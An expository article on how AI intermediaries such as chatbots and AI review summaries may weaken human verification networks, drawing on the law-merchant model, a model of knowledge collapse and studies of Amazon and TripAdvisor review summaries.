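# Reliance on AI intermediaries and the decay of human verification networks

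## What human verification networks do

When people cannot inspect something themselves, they often ask others who have. A verification network is a group of people who observe things first-hand, report what they find, pool their reports and can contest them. Examples include neighbours who compare notes on local tradesmen, the referees of a scientific journal, the volunteers who edit Wikipedia and the guests who review hotels online. Nineteenth-century credit agencies built such a network from the letters of local correspondents. In the 2020s many people began asking AI the same kinds of question. An AI intermediary is an AI system that stands between people and a verification network and gives them a verdict, score or summary in the network's place. Such systems are quick, cheap and often right. When they are wrong, the people best placed to notice are often members of the networks that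 the AI has displaced, and researchers disagree about whether those networks will still function.

### From one roof to a network

A household needs a new roof, but nobody in it can judge roofing, so they ask their neighbours. One hired a builder two years ago. She says her roof has stayed dry through two winters, but that he left a skip on her drive for a month. Her account is a first-hand report, meaning a statement by someone who observed what they describe. A second neighbour had a worse experience with the same builder. The household compares the two accounts, the builder hears of the complaint and gives his own version, and someone else on the street says whether that version is true. If the complaint proves justified, people on the street stop hiring him.

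Those conversations involve observing, reporting, pooling, contesting and punishing, and any of these can fail while the others continue. Observing took the first neighbour no effort, since she lives under the roof. Reporting took her ten minutes and may have lost her the builder's goodwill, while someone else got the benefit. Pooling helps only if the accounts are independent. If the second neighbour had merely repeated what the first told him, the household would have had only one report. Contesting requires people who know enough to object. A boycott punishes the builder only if the builder's next customers hear about the complaint.

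The neighbours know the builder's price and the number of leaks. This is hard information, which Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, describe as quantitative, easy to store and easy to pass on in impersonal ways. Its content does not depend on how someone collected it. A neighbour's sense that the builder hurries when he thinks nobody is looking is soft information, which is hard to record or pass on. A bank may hold both kinds about a borrower, in the form of a credit score and a loan officer's impression.

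A network also needs members who judge for themselves. An independent check is a judgment that someone forms without seeing the verdict being tested, so that the verdict's errors do not carry over into it. Without such checks, a network suffers from correlated errors, which are mistakes that several judges tend to make on the same cases, and adding more judges catches few of them. Keeping people apart is not enough to prevent this. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, points out that ten identical experts who never confer are much like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. Wright values independence because it exposes a claim to a wider range of objections, which requires people to have different skills and background knowledge as well as to make up their own minds.

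Wright also disputes a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is better evidence when they are more autonomous. The proof assumes that dependent experts agree on true hypotheses no more often than autonomous ones do. But dependent experts agree more often in general, so this assumption implies that all their extra agreement is on false hypotheses, which makes the proof circular. Experts who talk to each other can even do better than isolated ones if one examines the other's argument on its merits.

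### Why merchants asked about one another

Asking about a trader takes effort, complaining about one takes more, and much of the benefit goes to strangers. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) worked out when self-interested people will still do both. They were inspired by the Champagne fairs, a centre of European trade in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where a merchant could supply poor goods, go home and never come back. Merchants had their own commercial code, the law merchant. By their account, private judges heard disputes under this code but had little power to enforce a ruling against someone from far away.

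Each trade in the model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Two honest traders earn 1 each. A cheat who meets an honest trader earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. Two cheats earn nothing. If merchants know how others have behaved and care enough about future trade, honesty can hold even when the same pair seldom meets, because a cheat's next partner punishes the earlier cheating. But if no two merchants ever meet again and none can learn of another's past, every merchant always cheats.

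Milgrom and colleagues then add a judge who keeps records. Each round of trade now has six steps.

1. Before trading, either merchant may ask the judge about the other, at a cost Q. The judge says whether either has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two trade, and each is honest or cheats.
3. Either may appeal to the judge, at a cost C, but only if he asked in step 1.
4. If an honest merchant appeals against a cheat, the judge awards him damages J.
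5. The cheat pays, at a cost f(J) that is at least J, or refuses at no immediate cost.
6. The judge enters any unpaid judgment in the permanent record.

Merchants in this game can follow a simple rule. They ask whenever their own record is clean, trade honestly if both have asked and both records are clean, and otherwise refuse to deal. Victims appeal, and cheats with no earlier debt pay up. Following the rule is in everyone's interest if and only if

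(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

Here δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a merchant gives to the next trade relative to the present one. The left-hand side is the value of all future honest trade after the cost of asking. A merchant who refuses to pay loses that value, so he pays if paying costs him no more than that. The payment must also cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating, and bring the victim at least C, or nobody would bother to complain. The condition can hold even when cheating is lucrative and complaining is expensive. In one example, cheating earns seven times as much as honest trade, asking costs a third of the honest profit, complaining costs three times that profit, and half of the cheat's payment is lost in the transfer. Merchants still trade honestly if δ is at least 0.9.

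A merchant who asks about his partner's record also helps deter that partner from cheating others. Staying informed is therefore a public good, but only the current partner would know if the merchant didn't ask. The rules give each merchant a private reason to ask, because only those who asked can appeal, and partners will not deal honestly with those who did not. If nobody asks, the judge cannot warn anyone about a cheat. Nobody can appeal either, so new cheating never enters the record, and trade returns to the case in which everyone cheats.

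Milgrom and colleagues did not model a cheaper rival to the judge. Suppose a seller who hears no appeals offered merchants good guesses about their partners for less than Q. Merchants might buy the guesses to save money, and the judge would then lose their questions and, with them, their complaints. The guesses would be based on an increasingly outdated record unless the seller had another way to learn who had cheated.

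In this model, an intermediary is not harmful in itself. The judge is a crude intermediary who reports only whether a merchant has an unpaid judgment. He makes the network cheaper to run, because merchants need to go to only one place, but he depends on them to bring complaints. Merchants can also discipline him. In an extension of the model, the judge threatens to report a clean merchant as a debtor unless the merchant pays a bribe. Under certain conditions, the merchant does best to refuse and take no business to the judge that round, so the judge loses a fee and gains nothing. Milgrom and colleagues suspect that it would be harder to prevent bribes from real debtors who want to hide their debts.

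Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) dispute this history in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* They found that public institutions, not private ones, enforced contracts at the fairs. Milgrom and colleagues had called their model a stylization, tied to no particular place or date. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs are a poor example of merchants policing themselves, but the reasoning about who has reason to ask and to complain does not depend on the fairs.

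### Relying on people one cannot check

Unlike a merchant, who finds out when someone has cheated him, a patient may never learn that a diagnosis was wrong. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that nobody can escape this position by thinking for themselves. Each of us believes far more than we could gather evidence for, and much of the evidence takes years of training to understand. Someone who insisted on checking everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. Hardwig concludes that B can have good reasons to believe a claim by having good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for it, even if B could not follow A's reasons.

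Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups in different places then searched the pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article.

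Hardwig says a layman can check an expert only through other experts, as when a patient asks several physicians about a cardiologist. This refines the layman's dependence on experts but does not end it. A biased or dishonest expert does less damage among peers, because they can test the argument instead of accepting it, and they eventually discover the bias or dishonesty. The layman's safety therefore depends on experts who can test each other's arguments and still do so.

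In *Science Without Trust*, Machery (2025) rejects the view of many philosophers that science must run on trust. He distinguishes trusting a colleague's report, which assumes that she has good reasons for it, from relying on it, which assumes only that she can have good reasons and is trying to. A lost hiker relies on a stranger in this way when he follows the stranger's unsure directions and asks again when someone else comes along. Machery considers reliance justified if the signs used to choose whom to rely on really do indicate competence and intention. He quotes a senior scientist who stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data after some exciting early results, and later discovered that the colleague had been making the data up. The distinction is useful, but it mostly shifts the problem to finding reliable signs, because most of the signs available to a layperson come from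 other people who have checked. Like the hiker, a layperson who wants to check again needs a second person to ask, preferably one who did not get the answer from the first.

### AI inside a network and AI in place of one

A neighbour who uses a chatbot to translate her account of the roof, or correct its spelling, still watched the roof herself and is willing to say so, so the network has lost nothing. A household that asks the chatbot which builder to hire, and speaks to no neighbour, has left the network. It may get a good answer, but it cannot ask the neighbour a follow-up question, and if its own roof leaks next winter, the neighbours may never find out.

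Experiments on apologies give some evidence that people care about the difference. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) cites experiments in which people found an apology less sincere, and forgave less readily, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Light use, such as fixing the grammar, did not have these effects. Wojtowicz and DeDeo explain this by effort. A detailed apology shows that the offender has thought about the harm, and correcting the spelling doesn't remove that evidence. A report about a builder is different because the reader mainly wants it to be true, but effort still matters. Once a plausible account takes no effort to produce, detail is no longer a sign that the writer saw anything.

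AI meant to help a verification network can end up replacing part of it. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) proposes that software take over the tedious parts of peer review, such as verifying references, while people keep making the judgments because judgment is social and open to challenge. It also asks whether a journal would still need its other reviewers if a machine handled verification and one human expert weighed significance and equity. That arrangement would reduce a panel of three human judges to one, even if nobody set out to abolish the panel.

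### The thesis and its rival

The case for worry about AI intermediaries runs through four links.

1. People who get their answers from AI contribute less to verification networks, so first-hand reports and objections become scarcer.
2. The AI's summaries and scores lose or distort some of what the members knew, soft information above all.
3. The remaining checkers lose skill through disuse, or defer to the AI's verdict.
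4. The AI's errors therefore last longer before anyone notices them and puts them right.

None of these steps guarantees the next. Contributions could fall without harm if the missing reports would only have repeated the others, or if the AI could observe events itself. A poor summary does limited damage as long as readers still open the reports it is based on.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates how checking might fade among AI users who learn from their peers. With weak AI and hard tasks, checking collapsed when people could see others use AI output unverified, but became nearly universal when acts of checking were highly visible. Making checks easier did not improve outcomes. Checking declined gradually in the simulation, with no sharp threshold, which would make the decline harder to notice in real use. The model holds the AI's quality and the network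 fixed and greatly simplifies verification, and its authors still want data from real workplaces to estimate its main quantities. Its results therefore describe something that could happen.

Contributors might also move to other networks instead of giving up. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that AI agents will flood networks with plausible reviews and listings, diluting the work of good human contributors. The paper argues that human spam is random and tends to cancel out, whereas algorithmic distortions are correlated. But it also predicts that users will spend money or accept inconvenience to use networks that can certify that a participant is human.

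The rival view starts from the premise that the old networks worked poorly. News of a bad builder can take years to spread, and a newcomer to the street has nobody to ask. Customers keep quiet to avoid a quarrel, and the builder's relatives recommend him. Formal panels may not be much better. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* quotes a description of an experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which the reviewing committees did "better than random, but not by a very large margin". AI might do some of this checking better than people did. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) favours AI that produces evidence, for instance by running a quick test and keeping the logs, over checklists that ask authors for a paragraph of justification, which authors can game.

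On this view, fewer people asking their neighbours is no more alarming than fewer people consulting a private judge. Milgrom and colleagues describe how state courts eventually replaced the law merchant system. Because a state could seize a debtor's property or jail him, merchants no longer had to pay on every trade to keep informed about one another, a saving that grew with the volume of trade. They add that a full comparison would have to count the possible corruption of the state's enforcers.

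## Why better AI advice can reduce what people contribute

Under the law merchant, traders paid to ask about a partner because only those who asked could appeal. Most people who learn something useful to others have no such incentive to share it. A software engineer who fixes a rare bug gets a working system, but publishing the fix mainly helps strangers who hit the same bug later. That help is a learning externality, a benefit that others get from what one person learns and shares but that earns that person nothing.

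If an AI can fix a bug, an engineer may never do the work that a write-up would have described. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a society in which AI advice can likewise replace people's own effort to learn. In the model, better AI advice can help each person who takes it and still leave later generations worse off. In the extreme case, which the paper calls knowledge collapse, the general knowledge that a community shares falls to zero. The model doesn't include reviewers, complaints or dishonest sellers, so applying it to vetting is an inference.

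An earlier paper, *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, used "knowledge collapse" for a different process, in which AI output clusters around the centre of its training data and relying heavily on that output narrows what the public knows. In the 2026 model, knowledge goes out of date rather than narrowing, and too few people work to replace it.

### Two kinds of knowledge from one effort

To treat a patient, a doctor needs to know how the disease works and what symptoms that patient has. Acemoglu and colleagues call the first kind of knowledge general, because it applies to every patient, and the second context-specific.

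In the model, each person has to estimate two numbers. The shared number is the same for everybody and drifts at random between periods, much as new diseases and treatments appear. The personal number is different for each person and takes a fresh random value each period. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. Someone who gets only the shared number right may still earn something, like a doctor who can give rudimentary treatment without a proper examination, but getting only the personal number right earns nothing, since symptoms mean little to a person who understands no diseases. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, which means each is worth more to someone who has the other.

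Studying gives a person a private signal about their own number and also produces a faint public signal about the general number. The community pools these public signals and passes them on to the people of the next period. Each person's contribution is too small to make a noticeable difference to the pool, so people decide how hard to study based only on the benefit to their own case.

The model treats AI advice as a free extra signal about the person's own number. In the basic version, the advice carries no information about the general number. Its accuracy, τ_A, is measured as precision, which is one divided by the variance of the error.

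### How much effort is worth making

A person studies until the last unit of effort costs as much as it brings in:

B · G(X) · λ_I · g(Y) = e^(α − 1), where Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A.

The right-hand side is the burden of the last unit of effort e, and α, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply that burden rises. On the left, B is the extra payoff from getting both estimates right together (ΔX in the paper). X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and G(X) is the chance that an estimate with that precision is right. For normally distributed errors, G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. λ_I is how much precision a person gains about their own case from one unit of effort.

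Y is the person's total precision about their own case. It is the sum of the precision they would have anyway (1/σ², where σ² is the variance of the personal number), the precision they gain by studying, and the precision the AI adds. g(Y) is the slope of G at Y, which is how much a little more precision improves the chance of being right.

More accurate AI advice reduces how much a person gains from studying their own case. Suppose that someone without AI has a precision of 1 and is right about their case 68% of the time. Studying enough to add one unit of precision would raise that to 84%. If AI advice adds 3 units, the same person is right 95% of the time before doing any study, and the extra unit raises that only to 97%. The same amount of study now improves their accuracy by 2 percentage points instead of 16. It is sensible for them to study less, and they are still better off than they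 were without AI.

General knowledge has the opposite effect. G(X) multiplies the whole reward, so people have more reason to study their own case when the community understands the subject well.

### How the shared stock goes out of date

The stock of general knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·E(t)) + Σ².

X(t) is the stock in period t, E(t) is the community's total effort, and λ_G is the general knowledge that each unit of effort adds. Σ², the variance of the drift in the general number, measures how fast the world changes. Each period, effort first adds to the precision of the stock, and then the drift adds Σ² to the community's uncertainty, 1/X. In the model, knowledge becomes outdated because the world changes, not because anyone forgets it.

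If Σ² = 0.1, the stock starts at 5, and effort adds 5 units each period, then 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 0.2 = 1/5, so the stock stays at 5. The table compares this community with one whose contributions halve and one whose contributions stop.

| Added each period (λ_G·E) | Start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 4.29 | 4.04 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
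| 0 | 5 | 3.33 | 2.5 | 2 | towards 0 |

Halving contributions lowers the chance that a general estimate is right only from 97% to 95%, because the same drift takes less away from a less precise stock. Without any contributions, the chance is 84% after three periods and 64% after ten. The stock keeps falling toward zero because the drift has no limits. If the general number tended to return to some normal level, people could always guess that level, and the stock would stop falling somewhere above zero.

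These figures hold effort fixed. In the model, a lower X also reduces effort through G(X), so a community whose members began to study half as hard would end up below 3.9. Whether it would settle above zero depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward.

### When the stock falls to zero

Acemoglu and colleagues measure that response by the elasticity of effort, roughly the percentage by which effort changes when the reward for the last unit of effort changes by 1%. In the model it equals 1/(α − 1), and its critical value is 4. This is a steep response, since halving the reward would cut effort to a sixteenth of its original level.

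The threshold of 4 comes from comparing how much effort people make with how much is needed to keep the stock steady when the stock is already small. If a small stock shrinks to a quarter of its size, the reward for effort halves, because it is proportional to the square root of the stock. The effort needed to keep the stock steady falls to about a sixteenth, because it is proportional to the square of the stock. If the elasticity is exactly 4, actual effort also falls to a sixteenth, which is just enough to keep the stock steady. If the elasticity is higher, effort falls further and the stock keeps shrinking, and if it is lower, effort falls less and the stock recovers.

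When the elasticity is below 4, a community that starts with any general knowledge ends up with the same positive level of it. More accurate AI lowers that level, but the level stays above zero as long as the AI's accuracy is finite.

Above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI. While the AI is less accurate than some critical precision, a community can settle either at a high stock of knowledge or at zero, and a tipping point separates the two. One that starts above the tipping point climbs or falls to the high level, and one that starts below it loses everything. More accurate AI lowers the high level and raises the tipping point until, at the critical precision, they meet. Beyond it every community ends at zero, however much it knew to begin with. The long-run stock doesn't fade gradually as AI passes this point but drops abruptly from a positive level to nothing. (For some values of the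 other parameters the critical precision is zero, and the community would lose its knowledge without any AI.)

Once a community has lost its general knowledge, nobody can apply the AI's personal advice, so the advice is useless even though it is as accurate as before.

### Why welfare falls and why pooling helps

In the model, better AI advice can lower welfare even without a collapse. It raises people's payoffs today but reduces the stock of general knowledge that later generations inherit. As advice improves, the gain shrinks because someone who is right 97% of the time has little left to gain, while the loss grows because each further bit of general knowledge matters more when there is less of it. Under a mild assumption about how much people know of their own case beforehand, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that welfare peaks at some finite level of AI accuracy and falls beyond it, on both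 sides of the critical elasticity. When elasticity is low, people respond too weakly for the trap to arise, but welfare still sinks towards that of people who know nothing as the AI's accuracy grows without limit.

By contrast, pooling always helps in the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, who use the term to mean that people's findings reach more people intact. The model divides people into separate communities that share what they learn only internally. In a larger community, the same effort per person produces a better public signal, which raises the stock of knowledge and so makes effort more worthwhile. Larger communities also lower the tipping point. However, the result can be worse when an AI does the pooling, as Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues found with a companion model in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*.

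The protection grows slowly with community size, however. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in size raises the critical AI precision, the level that destroys the stock, by the same fixed amount. The best AI precision approaches a fraction 1/α of the critical one. Collapse is possible only if α is below 1.25, so in those cases the best precision is more than four-fifths of the critical one. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that a planner would stay clear of the tipping point, but the margin is narrow given that nobody has measured either precision.

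### When AI makes discoveries of its own

In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) write that the model's most consequential and most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. They point to AlphaFold, a system whose predictions of protein structures are now available to every biologist. AI can also increase what the public gains from the same human work. For example, a clinician who would never have found time to write up a difficult case may do so if an AI assistant drafts the report. A further objection is that the model fixes its two kinds of knowledge in advance, so it measures what people lose but leaves out skills that AI makes newly important, such as judging a machine's output.

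Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated part of this. In one extension, AI produces "synthetic data", findings of its own that add a fixed amount τ_syn to the stock each period:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ_G·E(t) + τ_syn) + Σ².

The stock can no longer settle at zero, because something always flows in, and even a small inflow is enough. In the worked example, if people stopped contributing and AI added 1 unit per period instead of their 5, the stock would settle at 2.7 and general estimates would be right 90% of the time. If AI added 5, there would be no noticeable difference from when people contributed.

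In the extension, as in the original result, more accurate personal advice reduces both human effort and the stock. But this result assumes that the AI's discoveries stay constant while its advice improves. If the same technical progress improves both, the stock could rise. In Kallel and El Louadi's version, the AI's contribution depends on its accuracy, so whether the overall effect is positive or negative has to be measured.

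In a second extension, better AI also improves how human findings are pooled, but the improvement must be large to change the outcome. Even if the community's effective size grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy, the stock of pooled findings still shrinks to nothing unless the growth rate is at least half the elasticity of effort.

How much AI can add depends largely on how easily someone can check its output. Acemoglu and colleagues expect real novelty where a machine can test each result, as in games and formal proofs, and much less where verification is slow or expensive. Mathematics is the clearest case of AI creating general knowledge, yet even there people seem to be sharing less. Pearce (2026), in *The two spheres of knowledge production*, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on AI systems that work through hundreds of open problems at a time. Mathematicians used to circulate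 lists of problems to inspire students. Tao says they are now reluctant to share their favourites, because somebody with an AI will solve them before a student can. This is one mathematician's observation, and it differs from the model, in which people stop contributing because they no longer need to learn, not because they want to save problems for students.

### How people might respond differently

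Nobody has measured the elasticity of effort in the sense the model requires. Kallel and El Louadi expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers keep up their training because of licensing, liability and reputation, however well a machine answers, while people who study only to get a task done may stop as soon as they can. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that professional training requirements make effort less elastic. The model leaves out the possibility that people spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they learn. The fall in activity on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, is consistent with the model but doesn't show whether the elasticity is above or below 4.

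Kallel and El Louadi suggest studying organisations that introduce AI assistants at different times, and comparing how much their staff contribute to shared repositories and documentation before and after. Such a study would have to distinguish people who contribute less from people who leave altogether, and detect reasoning that has merely moved to private chats. They acknowledge that it would measure how visible contributions respond, rather than how effort responds. Even a perfect estimate of their elasticity would need converting before it could be compared with the threshold of 4, because their elasticity describes how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, while the threshold applies to how effort responds to its reward.

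They also propose testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields that have passed the tipping point, as the human knowledge it draws on declines. That may well happen in practice, but it doesn't follow from the formal model, in which the AI's accuracy is constant. Finding that the advice stayed accurate would therefore not refute the model.

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the people in the model are all alike and live for one period, whereas real communities contain older members whose main work is to teach and correct others. Robbins takes the idea from research on human evolution, which found that roughly a third of adult women in every population studied are past childbearing age and still economically productive. These older members act for the sake of dependants, apprentices and their own reputation, and AI advice to beginners doesn't remove those motives. Even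 a few of them would supply general knowledge after beginners had stopped, so the stock of general knowledge would no longer settle at zero.

The mathematics supports Robbins on this, since a steady contribution from experienced people has the same effect as synthetic data, but it doesn't determine how high the stock would remain. Assuming a fixed contribution also ignores the possibility that AI leads beginners to learn less, which would leave fewer experts to fill the grandmother's role thirty years later. Robbins, like Acemoglu and colleagues, cites work by Enrique Ide on how automating entry-level tasks can interrupt the passing of unwritten skills from experts to novices.

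People in the model also get only one try. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects AI use to Rogers' paradox, a result from social learning theory. Copying takes less effort than finding out for oneself, but in a changing world it becomes less useful as more people do it, so a population that can copy may end up no better off than one that cannot. The paper describes earlier work in which the paradox also holds for people who copy from AI, but disappears if they go back and learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails. This does not help people who never notice the failure, such as a patient with a missed diagnosis.

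### Making AI advice worse on purpose

If very accurate advice discourages learning, a regulator could make it less accurate. Acemoglu and colleagues work out the best way to do this by adding random noise to the AI's recommendations when the elasticity is above 4. In the first phase, the regulator suppresses the advice entirely, so that people have to study and the stock of general knowledge recovers to a safe level. In the second, the advice returns, with its accuracy permanently capped at the level that maximises long-run welfare. An AI whose accuracy is already below the cap needs no noise. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes both phases as necessary in general, but according to the paper, a community that still has plenty of general knowledge can skip the first.

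The proof uses average welfare over an unlimited future to compare policies, so a temporary loss, such as patients going without good advice during a ten-year moratorium, does not affect the result. A real regulator could hardly ignore those patients, and would also need to know where to set the cap.

Kallel and El Louadi consider the policy politically infeasible. No developer wants to degrade its own product, and one that did so alone would lose customers to competitors. A common limit would require international agreement on a quantity that is hard to define, let alone verify. They consider rules within particular professions, or usage warnings like those on medicines, more feasible. Robbins compares the proposal to spoiling children's food so that they learn to forage.

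Better pooling avoids most of these difficulties. It raises welfare at every level of AI accuracy for which a positive stock can survive, so nobody has to find an optimum first. It also doesn't require anyone to withhold good advice. Kallel and El Louadi prefer it for similar reasons.

### From knowledge to vetting

In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer extends the argument to verification and contends that financial markets reward personalised prediction, which firms can own and sell, and underpay the people who validate and replicate claims. Fetzer proposes strengthening the "validation layer" through institutions such as universities and communities of validators that make claims open to audit and challenge. Fetzer does not support the argument with a formal model.

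The model can be applied to the street from the previous section. A builder's quality corresponds to the general number, which drifts as he hires new staff or grows careless. Customers' reports serve as the public signal, and old reports lose value as he changes. A household that gets an AI recommendation has less reason to look into builders, so it has less to tell the neighbours.

The model fits the neighbour with the new roof only loosely, though. In the model, people share what they learn without extra effort, whereas for her only the telling took effort. With an AI available, she might know just as much but stop reporting it if nobody asks her any more. Acemoglu and colleagues also extend the model so that public contributions can fall faster or slower than effort, which changes the critical elasticity. If halving effort cuts contributions to a quarter, because sharing is the first thing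 people drop, the critical elasticity is 2 instead of 4. If contributions fall only with the square root of effort, it is 8.

The basic model also assumes that the AI advises people on their own circumstances and leaves the general question to the community. But a household choosing a builder asks the AI the general question, whether he is any good, and the AI answers from other customers' reports. This makes the AI partly a tool for pooling reports, which would help the network as long as new reports kept arriving.

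People in the model also know exactly how reliable the shared stock is and weight it correctly. In practice, someone reading a verdict on a builder usually cannot tell whether it rests on reports from last month or from five years ago. Errors in the model's AI advice are also independent across people, so each mistake misleads only one household, whereas a real AI intermediary that misjudges a builder can give the whole town the same bad advice.

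## AI summaries on consumer review platforms

A traveller choosing a hotel can read hundreds of first-hand reviews, while a household looking for a builder may hear from only two or three neighbours. Most guests gain nothing from writing reviews, so the help they give strangers is a learning externality. Since 2023, Amazon, TripAdvisor, Yelp and many other sites have placed AI summaries above their reviews. Unlike conversations between neighbours, reviews carry dates and star ratings, so researchers can measure how they changed after the summaries appeared.

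### How Amazon makes a summary

When Amazon announced its AI review summaries in August 2023, 125 million customers had left nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings in the previous year. The company wanted shoppers to see the common themes at a glance. In *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, Zhai and Ching (2026) reconstructed Amazon's method from public statements and a document by the company's engineers.

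1. Software extracts the keywords that come up most often in a product's reviews, such as "battery life".
2. A second program scores each mention of a keyword as positive or negative, and then labels the keyword positive, neutral or negative overall. Reviews that mention none of the keywords play no part.
3. A small language model turns the keywords and their labels into a paragraph.

An average star rating, by contrast, counts every review equally. Suppose a kettle has ten reviews, four of which the seller paid for, and the software keeps any theme that appears in at least two.

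| Review | Stars | What it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Four paid reviews | 5 each | boils fast, well made |
| Customer 1 | 5 | boils fast |
| Customer 2 | 4 | boils fast |
| Customer 3 | 3 | cord too short |
| Customer 4 | 2 | water tastes of plastic |
| Customer 5 | 2 | lid falls off |
| Customer 6 | 1 | stopped working |

The paid reviews account for 40% of the weight in the average rating of 3.7. Speed and build quality are the only themes mentioned more than once, and eight of their ten mentions come from the paid reviews. All ten are positive, so the summary would describe a fast, well-made kettle. It would omit the four complaints because each customer found a different fault. Without the paid reviews, the average would fall to 2.8, but the summary would still be favourable because speed would be the only repeated theme.

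Real software may be less crude. If it grouped the taste, the lid and the breakdown under "quality", three of the complaints would count again. The method can also exaggerate a complaint. The Star's *Amazon sellers say misleading AI product reviews threaten sales* (2023) reported on a Bloomberg check of dozens of early summaries. One summary mentioned disappointment with the smell of tennis balls, though only seven reviews mentioned an odour and the product had more than 4,300 ratings. About a third of another summary was based on four critical reviews.

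TripAdvisor's AI summaries seem to be too positive. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared summaries with guests' reviews for 905 hotels in 21 US cities. On a scale from −1 to +1, the summaries scored 0.94 on average and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need a warning.

Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring tool, VADER, which adds up positive and negative words. A text that is mostly praise scores close to +1 even if it mentions a fault, so a fair summary of reviews by nine happy guests and one furious one can score higher than the average of the ten reviews. This effect explains less of the gap at poor hotels, whose summaries should contain plenty of criticism.

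### Why fake reviews count for more

Sellers bought fake reviews long before AI summarised them. On Amazon, they recruit customers through private social media groups, refund the price of the product and sometimes pay extra for a five-star review. Amazon's summaries use only reviews from verified purchases, and the company uses software and investigators to stop fake reviews. But the recruited reviewers did buy the product, so the verification rule alone does not exclude them.

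Zhai and Ching expected fake reviews to influence a summary more than an average rating, because a person paid to praise a product tends to list general merits, whereas a real owner mentions specific details, such as a short cord. They first tested this on older reviews that previous research had linked to sellers who bought reviews and to the people who wrote them. The fake reviews were longer than the others (61 words against 45) and more similar to each other. When Zhai and Ching grouped the reviews by theme with a common clustering method, 50% of the fakes fell into a group, compared with 42% of the others.

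Nobody knows for certain which current reviews are fake, so Zhai and Ching used proxies for their main sample of 16,921 products. Products that Amazon itself sells rarely have bought reviews, while those with a poor grade from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of reviews, probably have more. Amazon's keywords covered the equivalent of 74% of the reviews for products with poor grades and 40% for the rest. Summaries of the suspect products were also about a tenth of a star more favourable than those of similarly rated products on the same search page.

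However, RateBud's grades depend partly on the text of the reviews. Similar reviews might lower a product's grade, and they would also produce more shared keywords. Comparing Amazon's own products with everyone else's avoids this problem but creates another, because Amazon chooses what to sell.

Zhai and Ching therefore ran a falsification test, which checks whether an effect disappears where its supposed cause is absent. A seller can easily afford to refund reviewers of a $20 cable, but not of a $300 camera. If fake reviews explain the difference between Amazon's products and the others, the difference should disappear among expensive goods. It did disappear above $100, both in how many reviews the keywords covered and in how favourable the summaries were. This makes other explanations less likely, although expensive and cheap products also differ in ways other than the cost of faking a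 review.

The summaries may also have affected sales. After August 2023, Amazon's own products fell by about 10% in the sales rankings relative to others, while the suspect products rose by about 20%. The groups' rankings had not been diverging beforehand. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the summaries themselves. Zhai and Ching could not repeat the price test, because expensive products compete with cheap ones whose summaries may be biased. The grades also describe products as they were two years after the launch, so the same pattern could have arisen if sellers began buying reviews after their sales rose.

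More accurate software would not solve the problem and could make it worse, because it would be better at finding the themes that fake reviews share. But star ratings did not help shoppers much either, since half of the products in the sample averaged between 4.3 and 4.6.

### The fall in reviews on TripAdvisor

TripAdvisor added summaries to some hotels' pages in November 2023. *The Effect of Review Summary* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares TripAdvisor reviews of 619 hotels in Texas, California and New York with reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, a rival site without summaries, for the three months before and after the launch. TripAdvisor chose which hotels got summaries, so comparing them with others on the site could mislead. A change at a hotel, such as better staff, should affect reviews on both sites, so comparing the two sites removes its effect.

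Suppose a hotel's number of monthly reviews falls from 10 to 9 on Expedia and from 10 to 7.4 on TripAdvisor. Without summaries, the number on TripAdvisor would presumably also have fallen to 9. The method attributes the further drop from 9 to 7.4, about 18%, to the summaries.

Cheng and colleagues found that the number of monthly reviews fell by 18% relative to Expedia, and the average rating rose by 0.056 of a star. Reviews also became about 4% shorter, though the statistical evidence for this is weak.

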